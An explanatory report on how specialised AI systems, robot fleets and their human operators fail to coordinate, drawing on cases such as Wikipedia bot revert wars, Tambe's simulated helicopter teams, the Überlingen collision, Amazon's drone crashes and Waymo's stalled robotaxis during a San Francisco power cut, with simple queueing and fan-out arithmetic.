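# Coordination failures among specialised AI systems and their human operators, and what swarm and collective-intelligence methods do about them

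## What are specialised AI systems and swarms, and why is coordination a problem?

A specialised AI system is built for, or assigned to, one kind of task, such as moving boxes or reviewing code. Many such systems now work close to one another. Delivery drones share airspace, driverless cars share roads, and several programs may change the same piece of software at once, usually with a few people supervising. Each system can do its own job well while the group does badly, for example when two machines block each other, or when both do the same task and leave another undone. Some of the remedies engineers have proposed come from swarm robotics, the study of large groups of robots that work without a leader, and others from the study of collective intelligence, the ability of a group to solve problems or judge better than its members do alone.

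An agent is a machine or program that senses its surroundings and acts on them towards a goal. Examples include a robot that carries loads and a language-model agent, whose decisions come from a large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots. Sifakis (2026), in *Bringing AI to Autonomous Systems*, separates the actions an agent chooses from the events it cannot control, which include the actions of other agents. A driverless car, for example, controls its own speed and steering but has to anticipate what the next car will do. An operator is a person who directs, supervises or rescues one or more machines while they work. Operators also act on incomplete information, so they can add to confusion as well as reduce it.

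Researchers differ in how strictly they define "collective intelligence". Casadei (2023), in *Artificial Collective Intelligence Engineering*, includes any group that acts together in a seemingly intelligent way, such as an ant colony. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) attributes the collective intelligence of human organisations mainly to parallel work and the diversity that comes from specialisation. A mixed team of robots may gain from both, whereas twenty identical robots gain only from working in parallel.

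### A warehouse with 20 robots

Later sections use an invented warehouse as an example. In it, twenty robots carry boxes from shelves to loading doors. Ten of the robots come from maker A and ten from maker B. Two operators watch them from a control desk and walk out to free any robot that is stuck. The aisles are just wide enough for two robots to pass.

Maker A programmed its robots to keep right when they meet oncoming traffic, and maker B programmed its robots to keep left. Robots from the same maker pass each other smoothly. But when an A robot heading north meets a B robot heading south, both move to the east side of the aisle and stop, facing each other. Neither robot is faulty, and both serve the same company. A coordination failure is a bad joint result like this one, where the parties' goals are compatible and the cause is how their actions combine.

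A coordination failure differs from a conflict of interest. Suppose the company paid each maker per box, and maker A programmed its robots to keep maker B's away from the best loading door. A common passing rule would not fix that, though a different contract might. A coordination failure also differs from the breakdown of one machine, such as a robot with a seized wheel, which needs a mechanic. Real jams can mix these causes, as when one robot breaks down and the 19 working ones all reroute into the same aisle.

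Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, make a similar distinction between miscoordination, where agents share a goal, and conflict, where their goals differ. They also tested a road version of the aisle problem. They trained one copy of GPT-3.5, an early OpenAI language model, on the American convention of pulling right for an emergency vehicle, and another on an Indian convention of pulling left. The two failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulated scenes, while models without the special training failed in 2 of 40. The models are old and 40 runs is a small number, but the failures came from combining two conventions that each work well among drivers who share them. Hammond and colleagues expect better communication to make such failures rarer, except where a decision takes a split second or sending messages takes too many resources.

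### Planner, hierarchy or swarm

A central planner is one program that collects information from all machines and sends each one instructions. In the warehouse, it would track the position, load and battery level of all 20 robots and reserve each stretch of aisle for one robot at a time, so that the A robot and the B robot never meet head-on. It could also spread traffic across the loading doors. To do this, it needs reports it can read from both makers' robots, and the robots must carry out its instructions. If the planner or the wireless network stops, the warehouse stops too, unless the robots have a fallback rule.

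In a hierarchy, each maker would supply a program that directs its own ten robots, and a coordinator above them would divide aisles and doors between the two fleets. The coordinator can ignore individual robots' battery levels, but the jam returns if it lets both fleets into one aisle without settling how they pass. Teams of software agents can be organised the same way. In *Can Small Agents Collaborate to Beat a Single Large Language Model?*, Żywot, Chen and colleagues (2026) built a team in which one language model, the orchestrator, splits up a question and gives the parts to three helpers, which search the web, run code and read files. The helpers cannot talk to one another. The team's results depended far more on the orchestrator than on the size of the helpers, so using a weak orchestrator is a poor way to save money.

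Hierarchies of people need many levels partly because a manager can only deal with so many subordinates. Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) point out in *Distributional AGI Safety* that a digital coordinator could in principle deal with every member directly, making deep hierarchies unnecessary. The two operators at the desk can still only deal with a limited number of systems directly.

A swarm is a group of agents that act on local information and local communication, with no central planner. Each robot would sense a few metres around it, exchange short messages with its neighbours and follow simple rules, such as falling in behind a robot moving the same way. Such a rule can produce one-way lanes even though no robot is programmed to form them. A group pattern that arises from interactions in this way is called emergent behaviour. Losing one robot reduces the swarm's carrying capacity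 by a twentieth, and the company can add five more without redrawing a plan, but the operators have no plan to consult when something goes wrong.

In Casadei's classification, a robot swarm has many simple members that are largely alike, so 20 robots of two makes are a borderline case. How the group reaches its decisions is what matters for the warehouse. Each robot's neighbours also keep changing. *Fluid thinking about collective intelligence* (Werfel, 2026) contrasts neural networks, whose units keep the same neighbours, with ants and mobile robots, which may meet once and never again. A robot therefore cannot rely on having learned how the next robot it meets behaves.

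### The case for many narrow systems

A single system that can do everything might avoid some of these coordination problems, but *Shared Awareness Across Domain-Specific Artificial Intelligence* (Deroy, Bacciu and colleagues, 2024) argues against making that the goal. It argues that systems made for one domain are easier to control, use less energy and are more reliable than general ones. To illustrate control, it gives the example of face recognition, which a government can limit by specifying where and for whom border officers may use it. The same ability would be a threat inside a system that also makes educational and military decisions.

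Deroy and colleagues describe the coordination problems that specialisation creates. Delivery systems with different internal maps and goals have to move through the same space, and a diagnostic program has to work with another that recommends treatment. Drones from different manufacturers may collide even if each flies well. Unless these problems are solved, the researchers expect that either each system will stay confined to its own niche or rival brands will get in each other's way. Human operators also need help, because they have to understand the group as well as each machine. The researchers propose shared awareness, which is selected information that several agents hold in common so that they can coordinate. They argue that this does not require any machine to be conscious.

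Their premise about reliability is now the most dated. They wrote in 2023 and 2024, when language models did poorly on complex spatial problems and often needed fine-tuning, which is further training on examples from one field. The strongest models of 2026 are general-purpose. In medicine, one of the fields Deroy and colleagues chose, *LiveMedBench* (2026) compared 38 models and found that general ones consistently beat specialised ones. *General-Purpose Large Language Models Outperform Specialized Clinical AI Tools on Medical Benchmarks* (2026) also found that general models did better, though one reviewer of the first version saw fundamental flaws in the design. In *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries* (2026), however, practising American physicians rated the specialised tool OpenEvidence above GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.8, without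 knowing which system had produced which answer. In *Generalist Versus Specialist*, a news article on the dispute, Spichak (2026) considers the effect on patients the more critical question.

Part of the disagreement arises because specialised systems are compared with different things. *Medmarks* (2026) compared medical models with the models they were built from, and the medical versions did better on most of the datasets. Specialising a given model helps, then, but a newer and larger general model can still outperform the specialised version. The comparison also matters for robot controllers. *Scalable and General Whole-Body Control for Cross-Humanoid Locomotion* (2026) tested a single controller on 12 humanoid robots. It earned about 85% of the score of controllers trained for one robot each, but after further training on the individual robot it beat those specialists by about 10%. For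 robot tasks, *Reinforcement Learning Enables Scaling Generalist Robot Policy Improvement* (2026) found that single-task experts were still slightly better on average, but training on 16 tasks together took 2.9 times fewer steps than 16 separate runs.

The energy premise has held up better, at least for routine work. Deroy and colleagues relied in part on Luccioni, Jernite and Strubell, who measured 88 models on 10 tasks in 2023. According to *The Compression Paradox in LLM Inference* (2026), that study found that models fine-tuned for one task were significantly more efficient than general generative models. *Smarter, Smaller, Stronger* (Verdadero, Drobnjak and colleagues, 2025), a report for UNESCO, compared small task-specific models with LLaMA 3.1 8B, a general model that is also small by current standards. The specialised models used 15 to 50 times less energy and gave better output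 on the kind of data they had trained on. Their performance dropped on unfamiliar data, which is also evidence against the claim that narrow systems are reliable.

A small model need not be a specialised one, though the two are easy to confuse. *Small is Sufficient* (da Silva Barros, Giroire and colleagues, 2025) estimates that choosing a smaller but adequate model for each task would cut the world's AI energy use by 27.8%, with savings between 1% and 98% depending on the task. Energy use also depends on the kind of work. *Where Do the Joules Go?* (2026) reports that answering a reasoning problem takes on average 25 times the energy of a conversational reply.

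Coordination also adds to the amount of computation a team needs. *Phase-Scheduled Multi-Agent Systems for Token-Efficient Coordination* (2026) reports that code-review teams of five agents processed 42,000 to 71,000 tokens (pieces of words) per run. Between 29% and 38% of those tokens were context passed to agents that did not use it. Deroy and colleagues anticipated this, writing that savings in a single unit still have to be demonstrated in complex joint tasks. *PACE* (2026) cites work in which single agents matched or beat debating groups that had the same budget of thinking tokens.

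Claims about how easily specialised systems can be controlled rest more on argument than on measurement. A regulator can plausibly test a box-carrying robot more thoroughly than a system with no fixed task, but a group of such robots may not be as easy to control. Tomašev and colleagues at Google DeepMind give the example of a group of agents that produces a financial report. One agent finds the news and company filings, another extracts the figures, a third analyses the trend, and an orchestrator writes the summary. The group can do financial analysis although no member can do it alone. Building on Eric Drexler's 2019 proposal that very advanced abilities would come from many task-bounded services, they describe a network of narrow agents that becomes general as a whole. They say this scenario lies in the future, but their more modest warnings already apply. The behaviour of a group may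 not follow from the known properties of its members, so an inspector could certify maker A's robots and maker B's robots separately and miss that they jam an aisle when they share it. Responsibility is also hard to trace when many contributed to the result.

### General models in narrow roles

The argument still supports narrow roles, whatever the origin of the systems that fill them. Northeastern University's *Context Matters* (2026) describes how developers now build domain-specific AI on top of general models. *Small Language Models are the Future of Agentic AI* (2025), a position paper, recommends small models for repetitive steps and large ones where a job needs general ability. Tomašev and colleagues add that the best general model costs too much for most tasks.

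Small differences between members can matter a lot in such a team, because errors compound along a chain. If three steps are each right 80% of the time, and errors are independent, about 51% of documents come through correctly. If two of the steps improve to 90%, the figure rises to about 65%. Cambridge Judge Business School's *Transforming AI from Generalist Tools to Specialised Teammates* reports a larger gain from its own project. A three-step process with a specialist model at its two decision points correctly processed 64% more anti-money-laundering documents than a process built on the best hosted general model.

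Better models have not removed the difficulty that Deroy and colleagues treat as central. The warehouse needs robots in 20 places at once, so even 20 copies of one excellent general model would be 20 agents, each with a partial view. The copies would share a passing rule, which would prevent the jam between A and B, but they might all choose the same loading door. Connecting them would not be enough either. Sifakis observes that current message protocols give agents a channel but do not specify what they should communicate or why.

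Amanda Prorok, professor of collective intelligence and robotics at Cambridge, reaches a related conclusion about robot learning in an opinion article, *Extending robot minds through collective learning* (2025). She calls for a "mixture-of-robots", a collective of diverse and specialised robots that learn and work together. Gardner (2025), writing for the university, sets out her reasons. Each further gain in a large general model takes disproportionately more data and energy. Such models can also need hundreds of gigabytes of memory, so they run on computers outside the robot and respond too slowly for control that needs rapid corrections. *FIERCE* (2026) partly supports her on speed and computation, since it treats specialisation as a trade-off between performance and the computation required. The savings from training on 16 tasks together count against her argument, because the general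 approach used fewer resources in that case.

Deroy and colleagues want to let existing, dissimilar systems share selected information. Prorok instead wants robots to learn to collaborate from the start of their training, which she expects will also teach them the limits of their own abilities and when they need a partner. Maker A and maker B trained their robots separately, so her proposal would help the warehouse only if the two firms agreed to train them together.

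## How do machines that each work correctly fail together?

The warehouse jam comes from two passing rules that each work well on their own. Such incompatible conventions are one of five common ways that working machines fail together. A machine can also lack information that another one has. A team can act as if its members still agree on a plan when they no longer do. Two programs can keep undoing each other's work, and as a fleet grows, its machines can obstruct one another.

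### Incompatible conventions

Suppose a share p of vehicles passes on the left, the rest pass on the right, and vehicles meet at random. Two vehicles clash if one passes on the left and the other on the right. Either vehicle could be the left-passer, and each case has probability p(1 − p), so the probability of a clash is 2p(1 − p). This is 50% with an even split and still 18% when 90% of vehicles pass on the left. When the minority is small, the clash rate is roughly twice its share, so a 1% minority causes clashes in about 2% of meetings.

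The warehouse figure is slightly above half because a robot cannot be paired with itself. Twenty robots form 190 possible pairs, and 100 of them (53%) combine an A robot with a B robot.

Robots in the minority also clash more often. When 90% of robots pass on the left, a left-passer clashes in 10% of its meetings and a right-passer in 90%, so the minority has a strong reason to switch. With an even split, a single robot gains almost nothing by switching, so one maker would have to reprogram its whole fleet, and each might prefer that the other did it.

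The formula assumes that robots meet at random. If the company kept A robots in the eastern aisles and B robots in the western ones, no two robots would clash, even though half the fleet would still follow each rule. However, the company would have less freedom in assigning jobs.

Wikipedia volunteers run bots, which are programs that make repetitive edits. *Operationalizing Conflict and Cooperation between Automated Software Agents in Wikipedia* (Geiger and Halfaker, 2017) examines how these bots interact, including two that reversed each other 41 times between April 2010 and October 2012, although their developers had no real disagreement. A Wikipedia link can contain both the title of the target page and different text for readers to see. Mathbot, which maintained lists of mathematicians and mathematical topics, wrote out both parts even when they were identical. FrescoBot treated the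 repetition as a mistake and removed it. Mathbot restored it at its next daily update, and FrescoBot removed it again a month or two later. Readers saw the same words either way, which probably helps explain why nobody noticed for over two years.

### Information that one machine has and another lacks

In the mid-1990s Milind Tambe and his colleagues at the University of Southern California built software pilots for simulated military helicopters. In a typical mission, up to eight attack helicopters flew to a holding point and sent one or two scouts ahead. The others moved up when a scout reported back. Each pilot was a separate program, and the programmers had written coordination plans in advance, such as the rule that a scout reports when it has finished. Tambe's *Towards Flexible Teamwork* (1997) lists nine ways the teamwork broke down.

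In one run, a helicopter company's only scout crashed into a hillside, and the rest of the company waited indefinitely for its report. They were following a rule to wait for the scout's message and had no rule for what to do if it could not send one. In another run, a lone scout reached the holding point after all the other helicopters had crashed or been shot down. It surveyed the battle position anyway and then waited for the rest of the company. In a third failure, one pilot destroyed an enemy vehicle that the company was trying to avoid but did not tell the others, so the company planned a long detour to avoid the destroyed vehicle.

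Tambe's group first wrote a special plan for each failure after it happened, which was slow, and new failures kept appearing. The group then gave the pilots about 300 general rules of teamwork, called STEAM. Each pilot keeps track of which goals belong to the whole team. If it learns that a team goal has been reached or has become impossible, it has to consider telling the others before it drops the goal. If the member responsible for a task fails, the others can reassign the task, so another helicopter could take over from the crashed scout. Messages take time and can carry risks, so before sending one, a pilot weighs these against the harm of teammates acting on different information.

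People can create the same gap by instructing only one machine. Geiger and Halfaker found an example from August 2009, when Wikipedia's editors decided to rename a category of video games. An administrator told one bot, Cydebot, to move the pages to the new category but forgot to change a redirect that another bot, RussBot, relied on. As a result, RussBot moved the pages back, and Cydebot moved them again. RussBot's developer was watching closely and soon fixed the redirect.

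### A false belief that the team still agrees

STEAM depends heavily on messages, which can also fail. Kaminka and Tambe's follow-up, *Robust Agent Teams via Socially-Attentive Monitoring* (2000), examined what happens when the "beliefs" of a team's members, meaning what each program has stored as true, stop agreeing and no member detects it.

In the first example, three helicopters, a scout and two attackers, were flying to a point where the attackers were supposed to land while the scout went ahead. One attacker's sensor failed, so it did not register that it had arrived, and it flew on with the scout towards the enemy while the other attacker landed. The three were now following different plans, but none received a message showing this, and each program treated the silence as agreement. In a second example, one attacker missed the scout's call to join the attack and stayed behind while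 the other two continued the mission.

Kaminka and Tambe collected dozens of similar reports from the helicopter simulations and from simulated robot soccer. The agents involved did not notice anything wrong in any of these cases. People watching usually noticed quickly, because it looks odd when one helicopter flies on after its partner has landed. More than 30% of all the failures reported to the researchers involved a breach of the relationships between team members. This was a preliminary count from simulations, so it does not give a rate for real fleets, and most of the failures may have had other causes. The first example was also partly an ordinary fault, since it started with a broken sensor. The coordination failure was that the two healthy helicopters carried on as if the third were still following the plan.

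The researchers' remedy was to have agents watch one another. A monitoring program infers each teammate's plan from its visible behaviour and checks whether the plans match. For example, a helicopter that is still flying forward cannot be carrying out the instruction to land and wait. But the same movement can fit several plans, so a single monitor watching the whole team had to accept either some missed failures or some false alarms. When the team members did the monitoring themselves, a simpler method avoided both, and they had to watch only certain key teammates. Kaminka and Tambe proved this mathematically for their model of teamwork and confirmed it in simulation. Team members have the advantage partly because each already knows its own plan and has to infer only the others'.

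In the warehouse, a robot could use this method to work out that an oncoming robot follows the other passing rule, even if the two cannot exchange messages. But the method needs a library of the plans that teammates may be following, which maker A would have to get from maker B.

### Machines that undo each other's work

Many programs maintain something by comparing its current state with a target and correcting any difference. If two programs have different targets for the same item, each will keep undoing the other's corrections. This can continue until somebody intervenes, and each program will log a series of successful repairs.

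Researchers dispute how often this happens on Wikipedia. *Even good bots fight* (Tsvetkova, García-Gavilanes and colleagues, 2017) examined reverts, which are edits that undo another editor's change by restoring an earlier version of the page, in 13 language editions from 2001 to 2010. On the English edition, the average bot reverted other bots 105 times over the ten years, while the average human editor reverted other humans 3 times. But bots made far more edits than people, and a smaller proportion of their edits were reverts. Bots were also more likely than people to revert each other in turn, typically about a month apart. Most of the conflict was between bots that maintained links between language editions. Tsvetkova and colleagues suggested that the causes included slight differences in the editions' naming rules and the lack of a formal way for bot owners to coordinate.

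Geiger and Halfaker objected that a revert is not always a disagreement. In their example, human editors renamed the article on relations between Japan and the United States several times because they disagreed about dashes and spaces. After one renaming, a bot called Xqbot updated an old title so that it led straight to the article. Seven months later an editor restored the earlier name, and DarknessBot updated the old title again. The second update counted as DarknessBot reverting Xqbot, although both bots had done the same useful job using the same code.

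To measure how common such cases were, Geiger and Halfaker collected all the bot-on-bot reverts in seven language editions up to the end of 2016. There were 561,936 in articles alone. In about 94% of them, the reverted bot never reverted the other bot back on that article, and half of the reverts came more than 62 days after the original edit. They then sorted the reverts by the notes that bots attach to their edits and checked random samples by hand. Nearly 96% were repairs to redirects or to links between languages. Geiger and Halfaker estimated that about 0.5% of the total, or about 3,000 reverts, were real conflict, and no more than 4% on their most cautious assumptions.

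Their study is the better guide to how often the bots were really in conflict, because it examined what the edits did. But the share of real conflict between 2001 and 2010 may have been higher than 0.5%, because the two datasets differ in how many harmless clean-up reverts they contain. In 2013, for example, Wikipedia moved its language links to a central database, and one bot removed more than 146,000 of the old links from the English edition in 20 days. Both researchers had also worked for the foundation that runs Wikipedia, though they published their data and code. There is less disagreement about the present, since Tsvetkova and colleagues themselves believed that the conflict they had measured ended after the 2013 move.

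The remaining conflicts between bots could be intense. In July 2016, CyberBot II was supposed to add archived copies to references with dead links, but a bug made it delete part of the reference instead. AnomieBOT, which repaired broken references, restored the missing part, and CyberBot II deleted it again. They reverted each other 396 times, including 41 times in four days on a single article. The bug was an ordinary fault in one program, but CyberBot II would have damaged each reference only once if AnomieBOT had not restored the text.

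Copies of one company's software can also undo each other's work. AWS, Amazon's cloud-computing business, traced a major outage in October 2025 to the software that manages the internet addresses of its database service, DynamoDB. AWS had split this system into independent components to keep the service available. The cause was a race condition, an error that appears only when separate processes act in an unlucky order. *Technical Autopsy of the AWS US EAST 1 Internal DNS Resolution Failure*, a blog post by mohitmishra786, describes how two copies of the same program were installing address plans when one relied on an outdated check and overwrote a newer plan with an older one. A clean-up process then deleted the older plan because it was out of date, which left the service with no address. According to the post, the disruption lasted about fourteen and a half hours.

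### Crowding

Each new machine adds capacity, but it can also encounter every machine already there. The number of possible pairs among n machines is n(n − 1)/2, so going from 10 machines to 100 raises the number of pairs from 45 to 4,950.

This can lower total output, as an invented example shows. Suppose a warehouse robot working alone carries 10 boxes an hour, and each pair of robots loses 0.4 boxes an hour to braking and waiting. Ten robots then carry 82 boxes an hour and twenty carry 124. Output peaks at 130 with 25 or 26 robots. With forty it falls to 88, little more than with ten, although every robot still works. The arithmetic does not depend on a clash of rules, so output would also peak if all the robots followed the same passing rule. The peak would come with more robots if the aisles were wider or the jobs more spread out, because each pair would lose fewer boxes.

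Robots can crowd a radio channel as well as an aisle. If each of 100 robots reports its position separately to all the others, every round of updates takes 9,900 messages. In one of the failures on Tambe's list, two companies of helicopters accidentally shared radio channels. The interference wiped out a commander's first message, and the commander's company waited indefinitely.

Tambe also reports that coordination planned in advance was good enough for two or three pilots, but that many unexpected interactions appeared as the number of pilots grew. The missions and the pilots' behaviour became more complicated at the same time, so the number of pilots may not be the only cause. On Wikipedia, however, Tsvetkova and colleagues found that back-and-forth reverting between bots was more typical of the smaller language editions, perhaps because bots did more of the editing there. Crowding depends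 on how often machines need the same thing at the same time, so a small, busy site can be more crowded than a large one.

### The Navy's drone boats

In July 2025 the US Navy was testing autonomous boats off California when one stalled. While officials tried to fix a software problem, a second boat hit its side, went over its deck and landed back in the water. Reuters, which obtained videos of the collision, reported in August that the boats came from two rival makers, Saronic and BlackSea Technologies. The Maritime Executive's *New Video Shows Rare Drone-on-Drone Boat Collision off California* (2025) identified the stalled boat as probably Saronic's and the moving one as probably BlackSea's, based on their appearance.

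The public evidence does not show that this collision was an example of the problem of robots A and B, even though the two machines came from different makers. Reuters found no official explanation, and the Navy and both makers declined to comment. The account of the cause comes from one unnamed person with direct knowledge, who blamed software failures and human error for both this collision and an accident a few weeks earlier, when a BlackSea boat under tow suddenly accelerated and capsized the boat towing it. According to The Maritime Executive, somebody had mistakenly sent a command that turned the engine on.

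The same source mentioned communication breakdowns between the systems on board and external autonomous software. This sounds like a fault between a boat and the software controlling it, rather than between two boats. The Pentagon's innovation unit later paused a contract with L3Harris, which supplied software for some of the vessels. L3Harris said it stood behind the safety of its product.

Several explanations fit the video. The moving boat may have failed to detect an obstacle, and might have hit a buoy in the same way. It may have lacked the information that the other boat had stopped, which would be a coordination failure. Or the people running the test may have known about the stalled boat and failed to stop the other one in time. Data from the boats and the control station could show which explanation is right, if the Navy published them.

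### Two delivery drones and one crane

The record is much fuller for 1 October 2025, when two Amazon delivery drones hit the same crane in Tolleson, Arizona, about nine minutes apart. NTSB Reports (2025), an independent website, republishes the findings of the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB). Amazon's ground crews scanned the area for obstacles twice a day. They scanned it at about 06:58 that morning, before workers put up the crane between 07:30 and 08:00. The planned flight path was about 200 feet above the ground, and the crane's operator estimated that the boom reached about 197 feet. The first drone hit it at 09:49.

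The crane operator stopped work to examine the damage. NTSB Reports shows from the flight data that the second drone left Amazon's delivery centre at 09:56:25, about seven minutes after the first impact. It took a similar route and hit the now stationary crane at about 09:58. Both drones were substantially damaged and a battery caught fire, but nobody was hurt.

These records give the sequence of events but no probable cause. Within days, an internal Amazon review found no fault in the drones or their supporting technology, and the company said it would change its procedures to allow for moving obstacles, according to AvBrief's *Amazon on the Lookout for Moving Obstacles After Delivery Drones Hit Crane*. The Aircraft Owners and Pilots Association disagreed, saying that two crashes into the same obstacle within minutes suggest a "systemic problem", as quoted in FLYING's *NTSB Will Not Investigate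 Amazon Drone Incident in Texas*.

A single drone flying alone would also have hit the crane, because the morning scan was out of date and the drone did not avoid the boom by itself, so the first collision was not a coordination failure between machines. The second collision is a stronger candidate for one. When the second drone took off, the first had been down for seven minutes and had stopped sending flight data. If the loss of data had automatically stopped all departures on the same route, the second drone would have stayed on the ground. The lack of a common standard cannot explain why there was no automatic stop, since both drones came from the same maker and flew for the same company.

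The NTSB's account leaves open whether anyone at Amazon knew about the first crash before 09:56. If nobody knew, the failure was in detecting or reporting the loss of a drone. Otherwise, it was in how people supervised the fleet, and a better link between the drones might not have helped.

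## How do operators lose track of many machines, and how many can one person supervise?

A person who supervises machines has to know what is happening, what it means and what is likely to happen next. Researchers call this situation awareness. The National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022), a review by an American expert committee, adds that every member of a team must have the awareness their job requires. The team falls short if the member who needs a piece of information doesn't have it, even if another member does.

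### Opposite orders over Überlingen

On the night of 1 July 2002, a Tupolev passenger jet and a Boeing cargo jet were approaching each other at the same height near Überlingen in southern Germany. One air traffic controller in Zurich was responsible for both. His colleague was resting, so he was covering two workstations alone while also guiding a delayed flight towards another airport. Technicians doing maintenance had switched off the visual warning that would have alerted him to the conflict. The main telephone system was down, so controllers in Karlsruhe who saw the danger could not reach him.

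The controller noticed the conflict less than a minute before the collision and told the Tupolev's crew to descend. Seven seconds later, the automatic collision-avoidance systems on the two aircraft, which exchange signals with each other, issued their own instructions for the Tupolev to climb and the Boeing to descend. The Boeing's pilots followed their system, but the Tupolev's pilots followed the controller, who repeated his order. Both aircraft descended and collided, killing all 71 people on board.

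The two aircraft would probably have moved apart if the Tupolev had descended as the controller instructed while the Boeing stayed level, or if both crews had followed the automatic systems. The controller did not know about the automatic instructions, because his screen did not show them. In 2004, Germany's accident investigators criticised the late detection of the conflict and the Tupolev crew's decision to descend against the automatic warning. They also found that the rules on collision-avoidance systems were incomplete and partly contradictory.

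International aviation rules now require pilots to follow the collision-avoidance system even if a controller says otherwise. A fixed order of priority like this works even when the controller is overloaded, because nobody has to notice the contradiction first. It suits cases where the machine has newer information and only seconds remain, but would be a poor rule for a machine with a broken sensor.

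### Too little trust and too much

Although the Tupolev's crew followed a person when the machine was right, people also follow machines that are wrong. For *Overtrust of Robots in Emergency Evacuation Scenarios* (2016), Robinette, Li and colleagues had a robot guide 26 people through a building, then released artificial smoke and set off a fire alarm. All 26 followed the robot, although half of them had watched it navigate badly a few minutes earlier. The participants were visitors who didn't know the building, so trained operators might have been more sceptical.

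According to the University of Southampton's *AI-driven robot swarms evaluated to create larger and more efficient fleets* (2020), supervisors of robot groups who are overwhelmed or distrustful override the robots and may cause a failure, while those who rely on the robots completely can miss obvious errors. The article announces a research project and gives no figures for how often either happens.

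A machine can also depend too much on a person. *Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026), from Senator Edward J. Markey's office, cites an NTSB investigation of a Waymo robotaxi that illegally passed a school bus with its stop sign extended after a remote worker gave the car incorrect information. Waymo had told the senator that its cars can reject such advice, but this one acted on it.

Closer supervision would not prevent all of these errors. When machines act very fast or handle very large amounts of data, the National Academies committee does not expect people to step in before an error occurs. Operators may still be able to switch the machine off or change its behaviour afterwards. An operator in that position needs to see patterns across many machines more than the details of each one.

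### Robotaxis in a power cut

On 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to 130,000 homes and businesses in San Francisco (Fortune, 2025), and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns, but they sometimes send a remote worker a request to confirm that it is safe to go. Waymo says in *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) that its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, and that a spike in requests created a backlog and slow answers added to the congestion.

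*San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (Wang, 2026) reports that city officials cited company data showing nearly 1,600 stoppages of at least two minutes. A Waymo spokesperson told The Voice of San Francisco that just over 800 cars had entered the affected area between noon and 11 p.m., so some must have stopped more than once, although some accounts treat the number of stoppages as the number of cars. SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, reports that people had to retrieve cars by hand at least 63 times and that stalled cars delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes.

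The city's operators had lost contact with Waymo's operators. The head of the city's emergency department told a public hearing in March 2026 that emergency staff had called the company's hotline for first responders 31 times, and that one caller had spent 53 minutes on hold. The mayor reached the company faster by contacting executives himself. Waymo also kept trips running at first, because its protocol was to get passengers to their destinations. This was reasonable for each passenger but put more cars on the dark streets.

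The total number of requests does not explain the backlog. If each of the 7,000 crossings had taken one minute of a remote worker's time and the crossings had been spread evenly over 11 hours, 11 workers could have handled them. But the crossings were probably spread very unevenly, some requests may have taken much longer than a minute, and the 7,000 excludes cars that got stuck. Waymo has not published the hourly request counts or response times needed to show how much each of these mattered.

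*On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, a short commentary by the legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith published by Stanford's Center for Internet and Society, offers another possible explanation, which is that Waymo may have a poor system for sorting and assigning help requests. Smith marks this as speculation, but he has seen such systems elsewhere in the industry and says they can cause longer delays than a shortage of workers alone would. He also noticed that some robotaxis were blocking others. If the car at the front of a line is tenth in the queue for help, answering the nine requests ahead of it may not free a single car. An operator who sees each car separately cannot know which request to answer first.

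The cars all ran the same software, so they had no clash of conventions like the one between robots A and B in the warehouse. But their similarity made the problem worse, because the same unusual condition triggered requests for help from many of them at once. A shared report of the power cut, sent to every car and remote worker, could have explained why the signals were dark. Waymo said it was giving its cars more information about outages so that they would cross more decisively, and told the hearing it had created a system for sorting urgent problems.

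These changes did not prevent another jam. More than 30 Waymo cars got stuck in a parking area for the city's fireworks on 4 July 2026, according to KQED's *San Francisco Mayor Daniel Lurie Calls on State to Tighten Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026). This time the cars faced dense crowds and traffic instead of dark signals, but the president of the firefighters' union described the same chain reaction, in which the first car in a line fails to handle the situation and the rest stop behind it.

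### A queue for help

A backlog of requests can form suddenly. Suppose a company runs 1,000 vehicles that each need one minute of help per hour. That is 1,000 minutes of work per hour, enough to occupy about 17 operators full time. Because requests arrive irregularly, 17 operators with no spare time would often keep vehicles waiting, so the company puts 25 on duty.

Then the power fails, and each vehicle needs help six times an hour. The work rises to 6,000 minutes per hour, enough to keep 100 operators busy. The 25 on duty can answer 1,500 requests an hour, so the backlog grows by 4,500 requests an hour.

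That growth rate assumes that vehicles keep sending new requests while old ones are waiting. If every vehicle stops until it gets an answer, the backlog cannot exceed the size of the fleet, but most of the fleet ends up stopped. A vehicle now drives for nine minutes, on average, before it needs one minute of help. The operators release 25 vehicles a minute, so the number moving settles at 9 × 25 = 225. Another 25 are getting help and the other 750 are waiting, each for about half an hour. The fleet gets close to this state within 30 minutes of the power cut.

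The queue also remains after the traffic lights come back on. Vehicles again need only one minute of help per hour, but the same 25 operators take almost an hour to clear the queue. During that time, a road may stay blocked even though nothing is wrong with the signals or the vehicles.

Hiring another 75 operators for a rare event would be expensive, and they would need training and up-to-date knowledge of the roads. Reducing the number of requests is more effective. If a software change halves the requests in a power cut, the company needs 50 operators instead of 100. It could also pull vehicles off the road when the queue starts to grow, or let an operator answer a question once for all the vehicles at a junction.

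Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports that about 70 remote workers were on duty at any time in February 2026 for the company's fleet of 3,000 cars. That is one worker for every 43 cars, although not every car is on the road at once. If requests took a minute each, 70 workers could answer 4,200 an hour. Nobody outside the company can tell how close these workers are to their limit, because all seven driverless-vehicle companies that Senator Markey's office questioned refused to disclose how often their cars need help.

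### Fan-out, and why it is usually too optimistic

Fan-out is the number of machines one operator can supervise effectively. Robotics researchers estimate it from interaction time (IT), which is how long the operator spends on a machine before it can work alone again, and neglect time (NT), which is how long the machine then works acceptably without attention.

Suppose the operator has just finished with one machine. It will need no attention for a period NT, and in that period the operator can deal with NT/IT other machines. Adding the first machine gives

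fan-out = NT/IT + 1.

In the invented fleet, a vehicle normally drives for 59 minutes and then needs one minute of help, so the fan-out is 59/1 + 1 = 60. Dividing 1,000 vehicles by 60 gives the same 17 operators as before. In the power cut, the neglect time falls to nine minutes and the fan-out to 10, so the same division gives 100 operators.

The warehouse has two operators for 20 robots, so each operator needs a fan-out of at least 10. If freeing a stuck robot takes three minutes, including the walk, each robot must run for an average of 27 minutes between rescues. An operator who cannot shorten the walk can still supervise more robots if they get stuck less often.

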